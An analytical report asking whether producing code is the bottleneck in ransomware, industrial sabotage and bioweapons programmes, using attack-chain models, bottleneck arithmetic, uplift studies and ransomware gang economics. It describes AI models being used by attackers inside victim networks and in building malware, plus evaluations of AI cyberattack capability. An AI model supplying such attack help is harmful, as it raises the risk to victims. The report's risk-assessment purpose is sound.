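# Is Writing Code the Bottleneck in Sophisticated Attacks? Evidence from Ransomware, Industrial Sabotage and Bioweapons Programmes

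## The question, and the words needed to answer it

Ransomware operations, factory sabotage and biological weapons programmes are very different, but each goes through many stages before anyone suffers harm. At some stages the attackers write programs, plans, instructions or messages. At others they have to get into a network or a building, learn how a machine behaves, hire people, or buy supplies without drawing attention. The question of how much of the difficulty lies in the writing is an old one in security, but it became pressing when large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as ChatGPT and Claude) began to write programs and instructions for anyone who asked.

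Two attempts at industrial sabotage that came to light in 2026 seem to support opposite answers. In May an intruder destroyed three compressors at an Israeli food producer without running malware on the refrigeration controllers, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. ZionSiphon, a program that The Hacker News (2026) described as designed for Israeli water treatment and desalination systems, deleted itself because of a coding error.

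Faulty code was probably not the whole obstacle in the ZionSiphon case, though that was roughly the early reading. Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, an analysis by an industrial security company, called the program a poor attempt to generate sabotage software with a language model, by someone with little or no knowledge of desalination. Correcting the program's well-known mistake would not have made it work. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* went further and judged the program more likely a mock-up than a weapon, in which case there was no real attack for bad code to prevent.

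The question is whether producing code or text holds attackers back in a sophisticated attack. An attack is "sophisticated" if it takes several different stages and more than one kind of skill. Producing code "holds attackers back" if better code, or the same code sooner, would let them succeed noticeably more often or at noticeably lower cost.

The answer bears on how much danger AI adds, because language models are best at producing code and text. The security company Check Point first took VoidLink, a toolkit for remotely controlling infected computers, for several months' work by a team. In July 2026, Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* reported Check Point's later finding that one developer had used a commercial AI coding tool to produce the roughly 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. The line count doesn't show whether the time needed to write code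 was holding attackers back. If it was, the finding is alarming, but otherwise the developer saved some months on work that wasn't delaying attacks.

### The attack chain

Security analysts divide an attack into a sequence of stages, usually called a chain. The best-known version comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), which analysts at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin wrote for people defending office networks. The paper first appeared in 2011 and was reposted in 2020. The idea comes from American military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine calls these steps a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

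Their own chain has seven stages. Reconnaissance is choosing and researching a target. Weaponisation is packing a malicious program into something deliverable, such as an ordinary-looking document. Delivery gets it to the victim, often by email. Exploitation is the moment the program runs, installation gives the attackers a lasting way back in, and command and control is the channel they use to direct the infected machine. The last stage is "actions on objectives", when the attackers do what they came to do. In 2011 that was usually to copy data and leave.

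Weaponisation is the stage most like writing code, and more than a decade before ChatGPT, Hutchins and colleagues wrote that attackers typically did it with an automated tool. They also criticised security vendors for a "myopic focus" on zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. An intruder who exploits a new flaw but reuses last month's email and servers has changed only one stage of the attack, and defenders who recognise the other stages can still stop him.

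Programs also matter at exploitation and installation, and much of reconnaissance and delivery is reading and writing text, so counting stages doesn't show that code is only a seventh of the problem. The intruders Hutchins and colleagues described also returned repeatedly, so a failure at one stage may delay them by only a few weeks.

In February 2024 DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* applied this approach to language models. It asked at each stage of an attack whether the models helped beginners, experienced hackers or both. Models helped both groups write convincing fraudulent emails, but did not appear to find new flaws better than existing tools did. Those findings are now out of date, and by July 2026 Check Point reported that attackers had used AI in some form at every stage. The method is still useful, because Check Point's finding does not establish whether AI made any difference to the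 outcome.

The Lockheed Martin chain fits theft well, because a thief who can see the files has nearly finished, but it fits sabotage badly. Someone who wants to wreck a turbine and has just got into the power company's network still has most of the work to do, and the chain puts all of that work in its last step. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Assante and Lee (2015) therefore described attacks on plants as campaigns that must yield both access and enough information "to devise an effect". They kept the intrusion as the first stage and added a second, as Process Online's *The control system kill chain* explains. A SANS Institute poster (2015) lists the steps of the second stage as developing and tuning the attack, testing it, and then carrying it out.

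A biological attack departs further from the model, because there may be no network to enter. The attackers must recruit and pay people, obtain materials, and make a product that may not do what they believe it does. Hutchins and colleagues mention an older chain for roadside bombs, which began with the bombers' funding and fits a biological attack better. To cover all three kinds of attack, this report uses "attack chain" to mean the sequence of stages an attacker must get through, from choosing a target to achieving the aim, whatever those stages involve.

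### Terms, with a bakery

Most of the other terms are easy to picture in a bakery.

Code or text is anything a person can write down and pass on: a program, a plan, a threatening letter or a recipe. Access is a usable way into the target, or permission to be where the needed systems, people or materials are. A key to a bakery's back door is access, and so is a job on its night shift. Access can be very easy to get. When remote attacks warmed supermarket refrigerators across Europe in the autumn of 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the French ones had been connected directly to the internet with default passwords (ABC News, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, 2026).

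Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In the bakery, OT runs the oven and the cold room. The office computer that holds the accounts is information technology, or IT. An intruder who gets into the office computer does not automatically gain access to the oven's controller.

Process knowledge is understanding how a particular plant physically works and what would damage it. A baker who knows that an oven runs hot at the back, and what would crack it, has process knowledge of that oven. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* explains the Israeli compressor case in terms of process knowledge. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing what would destroy a compressor takes refrigeration engineering.

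Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as how to tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. People have long disagreed about how much a lack of it prevents someone with a written laboratory method from getting a working result. Tacit knowledge is easily confused with process knowledge, much of which is written down in manuals and wiring diagrams. An outsider may lack process knowledge only because the diagrams are in a locked office, in which case the obstacle is access.

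Logistics covers obtaining, moving, storing and paying for people, equipment and materials without being stopped. A bakery, for example, has to get its flour before dawn and pay its staff on Friday. This work is tedious for a bakery, but much harder for anyone whose purchases would interest the police.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. To measure a chatbot's uplift for an apprentice baker, for example, the fair comparison is with the same apprentice using a cookbook and a search engine, since those would be available anyway. DFRLab made this kind of comparison in June 2023, when it asked four people to solve hacking puzzles with either ChatGPT or Google. The comparison was the right one, but four people are far too few to measure uplift. Three of them had never written code and were novices, meaning people without training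 in the field. An expert is someone who has worked in the field professionally. The same model may give novices and experts very different amounts of uplift.

A threat model describes who might attack, in what stages, with what resources, and where someone could stop them. It must be more specific than a general worry about crime. For example, a baker who worries that a dismissed employee still has a key and knows when the till is full has a threat model, and will probably change the lock.

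### Two views

One view is that the instructions were never the hard part. Plenty of people would like to wreck a power station, and manuals and attack tools have circulated for decades, yet it rarely happens, so something other than written material must be scarce. Help Net Security reviewed a quarter's attacks on industry and concluded that the wish to destroy a plant is common but that knowing how takes years of work in an industry. On this view, ZionSiphon, if it was an attack at all, is what happens when a model writes code for someone who does not know what to ask for. The supermarket attacks also fit, in a way. A Darktrace executive told the Associated Press that nobody had used a zero-day, because the controllers were on the open internet.

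The opposing view is that models now supply more than instructions because, unlike a manual, they can examine the network an intruder has just entered and pick out the machine that matters. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes intrusions in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude and GPT-4.1 at most stages inside the victims' networks. In one of them, the AI identified an interface to the industrial systems and suggested a way to reach it, but the attempt failed. Kaspersky's analysts still expect such tools to soon make up for the difference between ordinary criminals and the specialists who built the major sabotage programs of the past.

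Help Net Security overstates the Mexican case when it says the model supplied the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare. Recognising an industrial gateway on a network is useful, but it falls far short of knowing what would break the pumps behind it. The second view can still hold, because it needs only the weaker claim that the model responded to the attacker's own situation, which written instructions don't do.

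The two slogans also contradict each other less than they appear to, because the first is mostly a claim about the past. If process knowledge or logistics stopped attackers in 1995 or 2015, that is good evidence about what is hard for people without a capable model. We cannot tell from the history alone whether the same things are as hard for people who have one.

### What the public record leaves out

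Testing either view requires cases in which investigators, courts, governments or victims have published both what the attackers did and how the attack ended. This rules out most attacks, and those excluded are not a random sample.

Published counts of industrial cyber incidents depend on what people are willing to disclose, so they don't show how many attacks took place. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, found 57 deliberate attacks with physical consequences for industry in 2025, down from 76 the year before, and said the figure was certain to be an underestimate. They excluded incidents under disclosure restrictions, reports they could not trust, and some in languages they could not cover. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026) lists 163 incidents for a single quarter because it counts any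 incident an industrial victim has confirmed, including data theft.

The public account of even a well-studied attack can change months later. Attackers struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, and Ginter and colleagues classed the attack as a near miss because the power stayed on. CERT Polska, the national response team, noted in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that public reports rarely describe attacks that hit both office systems and industrial equipment. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a parallel attack, not described in its first report, had stopped a steam turbine at a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. Anyone who drew lessons from the case that spring had an incomplete account of it.

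The most capable attackers are probably underrepresented among known attacks. Ginter and colleagues argue that a sophisticated tool loses value once defenders have seen it, so a state's hackers will use the least sophisticated tool that works and keep the rest in reserve. Their report comes partly from a firm that sells protective hardware and so has an interest in this claim, but there is at least one striking example of a tool that stayed hidden. Fast16, a program that tampered with the results of high-precision engineering calculations, dates from 2005, and The Hacker News (2026) reported its discovery only in April 2026. A survey of industrial sabotage made at any time in those two decades would have missed it. Even when an attack is discovered, investigators may not be able to identify the attacker. American officials who suspected Iran of tampering with fuel-tank gauges in 2026 cautioned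 that the intruders had left too little evidence to be sure, which makes it hard to say what skills or resources they had.

Attackers' use of AI is even harder to detect. According to Check Point, it usually comes to light through the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, and rarely through anything the victim had installed. The recorded cases therefore mostly involve careless users.

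A would-be extortionist who gave up after failing to write the program leaves no victim and no incident report. The same is true of a group that had its instructions ready but never managed to buy the equipment. We can therefore learn much more from published cases about what stopped attackers late in the chain than about what stopped them early. Writing the code often comes early, so these cases may well understate how many people it used to stop.

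## What makes one stage of an attack the bottleneck

Calling a stage of an attack the bottleneck can mean that it takes the longest, fails most often, or costs the most. These may be three different stages, so writing code could be the bottleneck in one sense but not in the others. The table shows an imaginary operation with four consecutive stages, using invented round numbers.

| Stage | Days | Chance of success | Cost |
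|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 10 | 0.9 | $40,000 |
| Getting access | 20 | 0.25 | $10,000 |
| Studying the target | 60 | 0.8 | $30,000 |
| Carrying out the attack | 10 | 0.5 | $20,000 |
| Whole operation | 100 | 0.09 | $100,000 |

Studying the target is the slowest stage, getting access fails most often, and writing the code costs the most, because these attackers have to pay a specialist. Which stage looks like the bottleneck therefore depends on whether we measure time, failure rate or cost. To settle the matter, we need to know how much improving each stage would improve the whole operation.

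### Time

Suppose coding takes a fraction f of an operation's total time and AI makes coding s times as fast. The other stages still take 1 − f of the old total, and coding shrinks to f/s, so the whole operation becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

In the table, f is 0.1. Coding ten times faster would shorten the operation from 100 days to 91. Instant coding would shorten it to 90, a speed-up of 1.11, which is the most any coding tool could achieve. Halving the time spent studying the target would shorten it to 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43.

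VoidLink's developer wrote it quickly, which implies a large s, but we can't infer f from that, so we can't calculate how much sooner anyone could attack with it.

Real stages also overlap. If one person writes the code while others spend twenty days trying to get in, instant coding saves no time. But a few days can matter a great deal to attackers with a deadline. A newly discovered software flaw is useful only until victims install the fix, so faster coding also improves the chance of success.

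### Chance of success

If the stages succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances, which here is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.09. Flawless code would raise that to 0.10, while guaranteed access would raise it to 0.36. Raising a stage's chance from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/p, which is 1.11 for coding and 4 for access. Improving the stage least likely to succeed can therefore increase the overall chance the most.

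The weakest stage has the most room for improvement, but AI may not be able to improve it. A model that didn't help with access but raised the chance of success at the final stage from 0.5 to 0.75 would make the whole operation 1.5 times as likely to succeed, even though access was the weaker stage.

### Number of attempts

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, so lowering the cost of an attempt lets attackers with a fixed budget expect more successes even if that chance stays the same. With $1 million, the imaginary attackers can try ten times and expect 0.9 successes. If code became free, each attempt would cost $60,000, so they could try sixteen times and expect 1.44 successes.

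That calculation assumes the attackers pay for new code at every attempt, but programs are easy to copy. If they pay $40,000 once and reuse the code, $1 million buys exactly sixteen attempts. Free code would then save them $40,000, which is not enough for another attempt. Cheap code increases the number of attacks mainly when each target needs its own program.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds damage to this calculation by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. In its illustrative figures for a year without AI, criminals make 80 million attempts to steal passwords and take over accounts, while attackers make 12 attempts at a strategic compromise of a whole country. Both succeed one time in ten. The thefts do $80 billion of harm at $10,000 per success, and the strategic attacks do $12 billion at $10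 billion per success. Anterola and colleagues picked the numbers to fit an estimated global total, so they aren't findings about crime, but they show that we can infer little about harm from the chance of success if we don't know the number of attempts.

More attempts can also lower the average chance of success. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI draws less skilled people into the most demanding attacks, where most of them fail. The success rate would then fall while the number of successful attacks rose.

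In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these quantities AI changes most. They modelled nine different cyberattacks using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. None of the four consistently accounted for most of the estimated increase in harm. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the estimates for eight of the nine models came from a language model playing five imaginary experts. Nine human experts also gave estimates for the other model, which covered ransomware, and they expected much larger increases in risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large.

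### Where the simple formulas fail

Stages are rarely independent, because someone who is good at one is often good at the next. Suppose there are 100 attackers and two stages, and 50 of the attackers can pass each stage. About 25 will pass both if skill at one stage is unrelated to skill at the other, but all 50 will if the same people can pass each stage.

If all hundred get a tool that guarantees success at the first stage, the number who succeed at both doubles in the independent case, from 25 to 50. In the other case it doesn't change, because the fifty who would have failed the first stage now fail the second. A tool that made people more competent at everything could help at both stages, and a study of only one stage would miss its effect on the other.

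Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking for the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the one before. These chances can be multiplied, but each describes only the attackers who reach that stage. Among the hundred attackers with linked skills, everyone who reaches the second stage passes it before the tool arrives, but only half do afterwards. Changing the chance of passing the first stage therefore also changes the chance of passing the second. Murray and colleagues also treat every stage as either a success or a failure, though they acknowledge that a real intruder can get in but leave traces that make later stages harder.

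Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage can give a figure far from the measured success rate. Anterola and colleagues got 0.084 this way for a ransomware scenario, whereas Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries, a rate of 0.60. No model released before 2026 had completed that simulation. The comparison is rough because the estimate and the test used different scenarios, and every run of the test began with the same way in. Dependence between stages may therefore not explain the whole gap, but it is a good reason to distrust an estimate made by multiplying many guesses.

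Attackers also substitute one route for another. If a fraudulent email and a software flaw each give an independent 0.5 chance of getting in, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. A defender who blocks one route lowers this only to 0.5. If AI adds a third independent route that works half the time, the total rises only from 0.75 to 0.875. And if attackers can rent a program, the difficulty of writing one holds them back no more than the rental price does.

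Removing one bottleneck makes another stage the bottleneck. In the imaginary operation, the final stage is the weakest once access is certain. Time shifts in the same way. If AI cuts the study stage from 60 days to 6, the whole operation takes 46 days, and coding's share of that time rises from 10 to 22 per cent. Instant coding would then make the operation 1.28 times as fast, so a finding that code makes little difference can go out of date without any change in how people write code.

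Governments met the same difficulty before language models existed. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* reviewed a 2006 American assessment that relied on event trees, diagrams in which each stage branches into possible outcomes, each with a probability. The review concluded that event trees alone were insufficient for modelling terrorism. A terrorist who fails at one stage, unlike a pump that breaks, can look for a way round it.

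### Different attackers, different bottlenecks

A novice may be weak at every stage. If the chances of success at the four stages are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the whole attack has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding. If coding is one of the 0.1 stages, flawless code raises that to 1 in 500. Code was as much of a bottleneck as any other stage, but the novice will still almost certainly fail with it removed. Across ten thousand such novices trying once each, however, flawless code would raise the expected number of successes from two to twenty.

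The code is also unlikely to be flawless. In its 2023 experiment, DFRLab found that ChatGPT could help novices write working code faster, but that they would struggle to notice when its answers were wrong.

A criminal group that rents or reuses its programs has probably dealt with the coding stage already. It can drop a difficult victim and try another, so it is more likely to be limited by the cost of each attempt and the number of people available to make them. A state usually has programmers and money, but it may have to attack one particular target, and it may not get a second try if the target's owners discover the intrusion. Its bottleneck may be access to that target, knowledge of it, or time, if the government wants a result by a certain date.

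These are only tendencies. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped either weak or strong attackers more, though their use of simulated experts limits that result too.

### Google DeepMind's cost estimates

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to locate bottlenecks in real cyberattacks. The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. From these and other incident records, they chose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and zero-day attacks.

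They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks made since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. The experts estimated the days of work and the expenses that a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need for each of the seven stages in the Lockheed Martin chain. The researchers converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

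Weaponisation, the stage closest to writing code, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks, more than any other stage, and averaged about 36 per cent of the cost. Reconnaissance, the next most common, was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19 per cent of the cost.

This is evidence that code holds attackers back, but only by adding expense. If weaponisation were free and every attack needed new code, the same money would pay for roughly one and a half times as many attacks. The estimates don't show how often attackers fail at weaponisation. A Google specialist might find it long and dull but be sure of succeeding, while a novice might never finish. The experts also had detailed descriptions of what the original attackers did and achieved in each phase, so much of the work of deciding what to do was already done for the specialist they imagined.

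The results also depend on which attacks are included. The thirteen cases are among the most damaging on record, which explains why the 36 per cent figure seems at odds with the automated tools that Hutchins and colleagues described. A single case can also change the averages greatly. The final stage cost $525,000 on average with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation included and $16,500 without it.

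Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an AI model on 50 unpublished hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model whose scores are now out of date, solved 11. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges on avoiding detection or attribution, 30 per cent of those on developing malware, 11 per cent of those on gathering information and 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws.

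The finding about other people's tests has held up better. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluations had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access once inside), where they thought AI had significant potential. Their own results support that view for evasion. The model failed most of the reconnaissance challenges, so the case for reconnaissance rests more on what attackers had been asking AI to do.

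Their method can't measure uplift. The 12,000 records cover attempts to use AI, and attackers may often ask for help with things they could have done without it. Some of the records come from Gemini, Google's own model, and these leave out attackers who used a competitor's model instead. The challenges tested what a model could do alone on short, separate tasks, and the results don't show how likely a real operation would be to succeed.

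### Who gets through a long chain

The published models in biology are more abstract, and estimate who is likely to complete the whole chain. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a series of steps from an actor's intent to a biological event. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power, which roughly means skill and resources. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for the weakest actors and close to one for the strongest. There are a great many weak actors and a few strong ones.

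They found that if an attack did occur, the expected perpetrator would be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 0.9 chance. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak actors and 5.9 for the strong ones. With two steps, it is 100 for the weak actors and about 8 for the strong ones. Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten but barely changes the strong actors'.

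Sandberg and Nelson warn that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack as the number of steps falls. If AI did a whole step for everyone, it would change which actors pose the greatest threat as well as how many attacks to expect. But they add that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most, so removing an easy step changes little.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that one step towards the most catastrophic kind of biological attack is so much harder than the others that only well-resourced actors could get past it. Montague says it is tens of thousands of times harder, or more, but doesn't measure the difference, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion. If Montague is roughly right, counting the poorly resourced actors whom AI helps with the easier steps would greatly exaggerate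 the danger.

Data could in principle show which stage of an attack is the bottleneck. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) proposes giving each step two probabilities, one with AI and one without. But when Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk, they found the evidence insufficient. Expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage were among the main things missing.

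## Ransomware: access, trust and getting paid

Ransomware comes closer than most attacks to supplying the data that such estimates lack. It scrambles a victim's files so that only someone with the key can read them. Criminals sell the victim the key, and many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. They rent out the program and buy and sell several other stages of an attack as services, so the prices give a rough idea of what is scarce. Police and leakers have also published some of the gangs' records.

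### Who does what

Developers write the ransomware and run the website where the gang names its victims. They rent both to affiliates, criminals who carry out the intrusions and keep most of the ransom. An affiliate can break into a network alone or buy entry from an access broker who has already broken in. If the victim replies to the ransom note, a negotiator haggles over the price. Launderers then make any payment hard to trace.

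Arrests reflect the same division of labour. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that in one investigation of LockBit, for years the largest ransomware service, police detained a developer, an alleged affiliate, a person involved in money laundering and the owner of a web-hosting business.

| Stage | Who usually does it | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | Developers | Very little, since affiliates can rent it |
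| Getting in | Affiliates or access brokers | Entry to a victim who can afford a large ransom |
| Working through the network | Affiliates | Skilled people's time |
| Negotiating | Affiliates or the gang's staff | Victims who believe that paying will help |
| Laundering | Outside specialists | Services that police have not reached |

LockBit's developers took 20 per cent of each ransom. That share paid for the program, the website, the negotiating system and the use of a name that victims feared, so the program alone was worth less than a fifth of the proceeds. Access to a victim's network could cost even less. KELA, an Israeli company that monitors criminal forums, studied more than a thousand offers of network access from the year to June 2021 and found a median price of $1,000.

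At those prices, neither code nor access looks like the bottleneck for a criminal with some savings. But criminals can buy only what is on sale. An affiliate who wants to enter one particular hospital may find nobody selling access to it, and a cheap listing may lead to a company that has good backups and doesn't intend to pay. The affiliate's 80 per cent has to make up for the work inside the network, the risk of prison and the attempts that earn nothing.

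Laundering capacity is probably not scarce either. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion from all kinds of crime in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransomware brought in about a twentieth of that. Safe services are harder to find. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* reported Chainalysis's view that police action and sanctions against shared services such as hosting had raised criminals' costs.

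### Conti's payroll

Chainalysis estimates that Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, took at least $180 million from victims in 2021. In February 2022, days after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone with access to its chat system published tens of thousands of internal messages.

*Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* (2022), by the American security journalist Brian Krebs, describes a gang that in many ways resembled a badly run software company. Conti had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff at different times, with separate teams and budgets for programming, testing, administration and intrusions. Junior staff mostly earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week, and so many left that managers were always recruiting. Check Point, which also analysed the gang's messages, found that Conti fined poor performers and named an employee of the month. Negotiators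 earned a commission of 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ransom.

If a hundred people had each earned $2,000 a month, Conti's wage bill would have been $2.4 million a year, or just over 1 per cent of its takings. Senior people earned more, so the real bill was higher, but the gang could clearly afford programmers. Keeping a hundred people paid, busy and loyal was harder. In August 2021 a subordinate who complained of receiving only $1,500 published the gang's instructions for intrusions. Shortly before the larger leak, a manager told staff that the boss had gone quiet, there was no money for wages, and they should take two or three months off. Conti closed within three months of the leak, and many of its members moved to other gangs.

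### Two ransoms

In May 2021 an affiliate of the DarkSide gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company's chief executive told the Senate that the intruder used the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login check. The ransomware affected office computers, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution.

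Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the Justice Department seized 63.7 of them, or 85 per cent of the payment. The tracing company Elliptic identified the seized bitcoin as the share of the affiliate, who had broken in and been paid but could not keep the money. DarkSide had already announced that it was closing, saying it had lost control of its servers.

In February 2024, a ransomware affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments and prescriptions for much of American medicine. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the intruder used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, then spent nine days inside before running the ransomware. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

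The affiliate had rented the program from a gang called BlackCat. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, and in early March someone using the name Notchy complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had kept all of it and suspended Notchy's account. BlackCat put up a fake notice that police had seized its website, and disappeared. Notchy claimed to still have the stolen data, and in April another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment from UnitedHealth for it.

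This affiliate had completed every technical stage, but the agreement between the criminals failed, and no court would enforce it. The attack still cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024 and disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country. A bottleneck in getting paid limits criminals' income, but it limits harm only if it eventually deters them from attacking.

### LockBit's unpaid affiliates

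In most famous ransomware cases somebody paid, so LockBit's records give a better idea of how often affiliates fail. British police infiltrated the service in February 2024 and obtained data on its users. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* gives figures for 194 affiliates, all of whom had access to the same working program.

Of these, 46 never built an attack with it. Another 29 built at least one but never negotiated with a victim, and 39 negotiated but appear never to have received a ransom. Up to 114 affiliates, or 59 per cent, therefore paid thousands to join and earned nothing. Some may have joined only weeks before the police arrived, and the agency could have missed payments made elsewhere. Still, most of those who rented the ransomware instead of writing their own apparently made no money from it. Hackread's *LockBit Leak Shows Affiliates Use Pressure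 Tactics, Rarely Get Paid* found much the same in a later leak of the gang's data.

LockBit also gave victims reasons not to pay. The National Crime Agency found that the gang's decryption tool failed in many cases after victims paid, and that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data as promised. Two criminal forums also banned LockBit's front man as untrustworthy a few weeks before the police operation, according to WatchGuard.

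The police obtained LockBit's source code, but the group could still make ransomware and soon had a new website. Its affiliates were harder to replace. By May 2024 the National Crime Agency counted only 69 active affiliates and reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. The agency was judging its own operation over a short period, but the decline seems to have lasted. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that LockBit, which had since relaunched, posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026. Researchers suggested that affiliates who had moved to rival services had chosen not to return.

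### When the code leaked

If the program were the bottleneck, giving it away should produce many more profitable attacks. Leaks in 2021 and 2022 provided a rough test of this. The source code for Babuk ransomware leaked in 2021, and Conti's followed in early 2022. In September 2022 someone, apparently an angry developer, published the tool that LockBit's affiliates used to prepare the program for each victim.

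The number of ransomware programs rose before the number of attacks did. The security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families derived from Babuk's code. Another company, Fortinet, counted more than 10,000 ransomware variants in the first half of 2022, nearly twice as many as in the previous six months, though one gang can produce many variants. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, counted 2,566 victims on gangs' websites in 2021, 2,679 in 2022 and 3,998 in 2023.

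Payments followed a different course. The totals below are Chainalysis's estimates. The figures for 2020 to 2022 date from early 2024, and the company has since revised its totals for some years upwards.

| Year | Ransoms paid | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $905 million | |
| 2021 | $983 million | Babuk code leaks; Colonial Pipeline attack |
| 2022 | $567 million | Conti and LockBit leaks; invasion of Ukraine |
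| 2023 | $1.25 billion | Large data-theft campaign by the Cl0p gang |
| 2024 | $892 million | Police infiltrate LockBit; BlackCat disappears |
| 2025 | $820 million | Claimed attacks rise by about half |

Ransom payments fell by about 42 per cent in 2022, the year when two of the best-known ransomware programs were leaked and became free. Payments roughly doubled in 2023, then fell in each of the next two years. These totals can't show whether the free code was useless to criminals or took a year to help them, because we don't know what payments would have been without the leaks.

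Several other changes pushed payments down. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, found that the share of its clients who paid fell from 70 per cent in 2020 to 50 per cent in 2021 and 41 per cent in 2022. After Conti sided with the Russian government, many victims and their advisers feared that paying the gang would break sanctions. The leaks may have increased criminals' income slightly, but by less than these changes reduced it.

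The experiment also tested less than it seems to, because affiliates could already rent good programs in 2021. The leaks mostly saved them the developers' cut and did not help them find victims. Fewer affiliates took advantage of that saving than one might expect. LockBit's users built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and its tool was free for most of that period. Affiliates who kept paying for a program they could copy were presumably paying for updates, the negotiating system and the name.

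Akira, a gang that appeared in 2023, is the best evidence that leaked code mattered. Its early program resembled Conti's, and American agencies estimated that the gang had taken about $244 million by September 2025. But the security company Arctic Wolf traced payments from Akira to people connected with Conti. Experienced criminals may have brought their skills and contacts along with the code, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

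### Fewer victims pay

Cl0p's campaigns show that the earnings from a technical method can change over time. The gang buys a zero-day in widely used business software, steals data from as many users as possible, and extorts them all. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the first such campaign, in early 2021. The flaw reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Cl0p probably earned tens of millions. Cl0p used this method for the fifth time in late 2025, and Coveware argues that such campaigns have become much less effective because victims now respond differently.

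The 2025 totals fit this account. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reported that payments fell by about 8 per cent while claimed attacks rose by about 50 per cent, so the average claimed attack brought in roughly 39 per cent less. According to *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*, the share of ransoms paid fell to a low of 28 per cent, which Chainalysis attributed partly to better incident response. However, Bashir (2026) reported that the median payment rose by 368 per cent.

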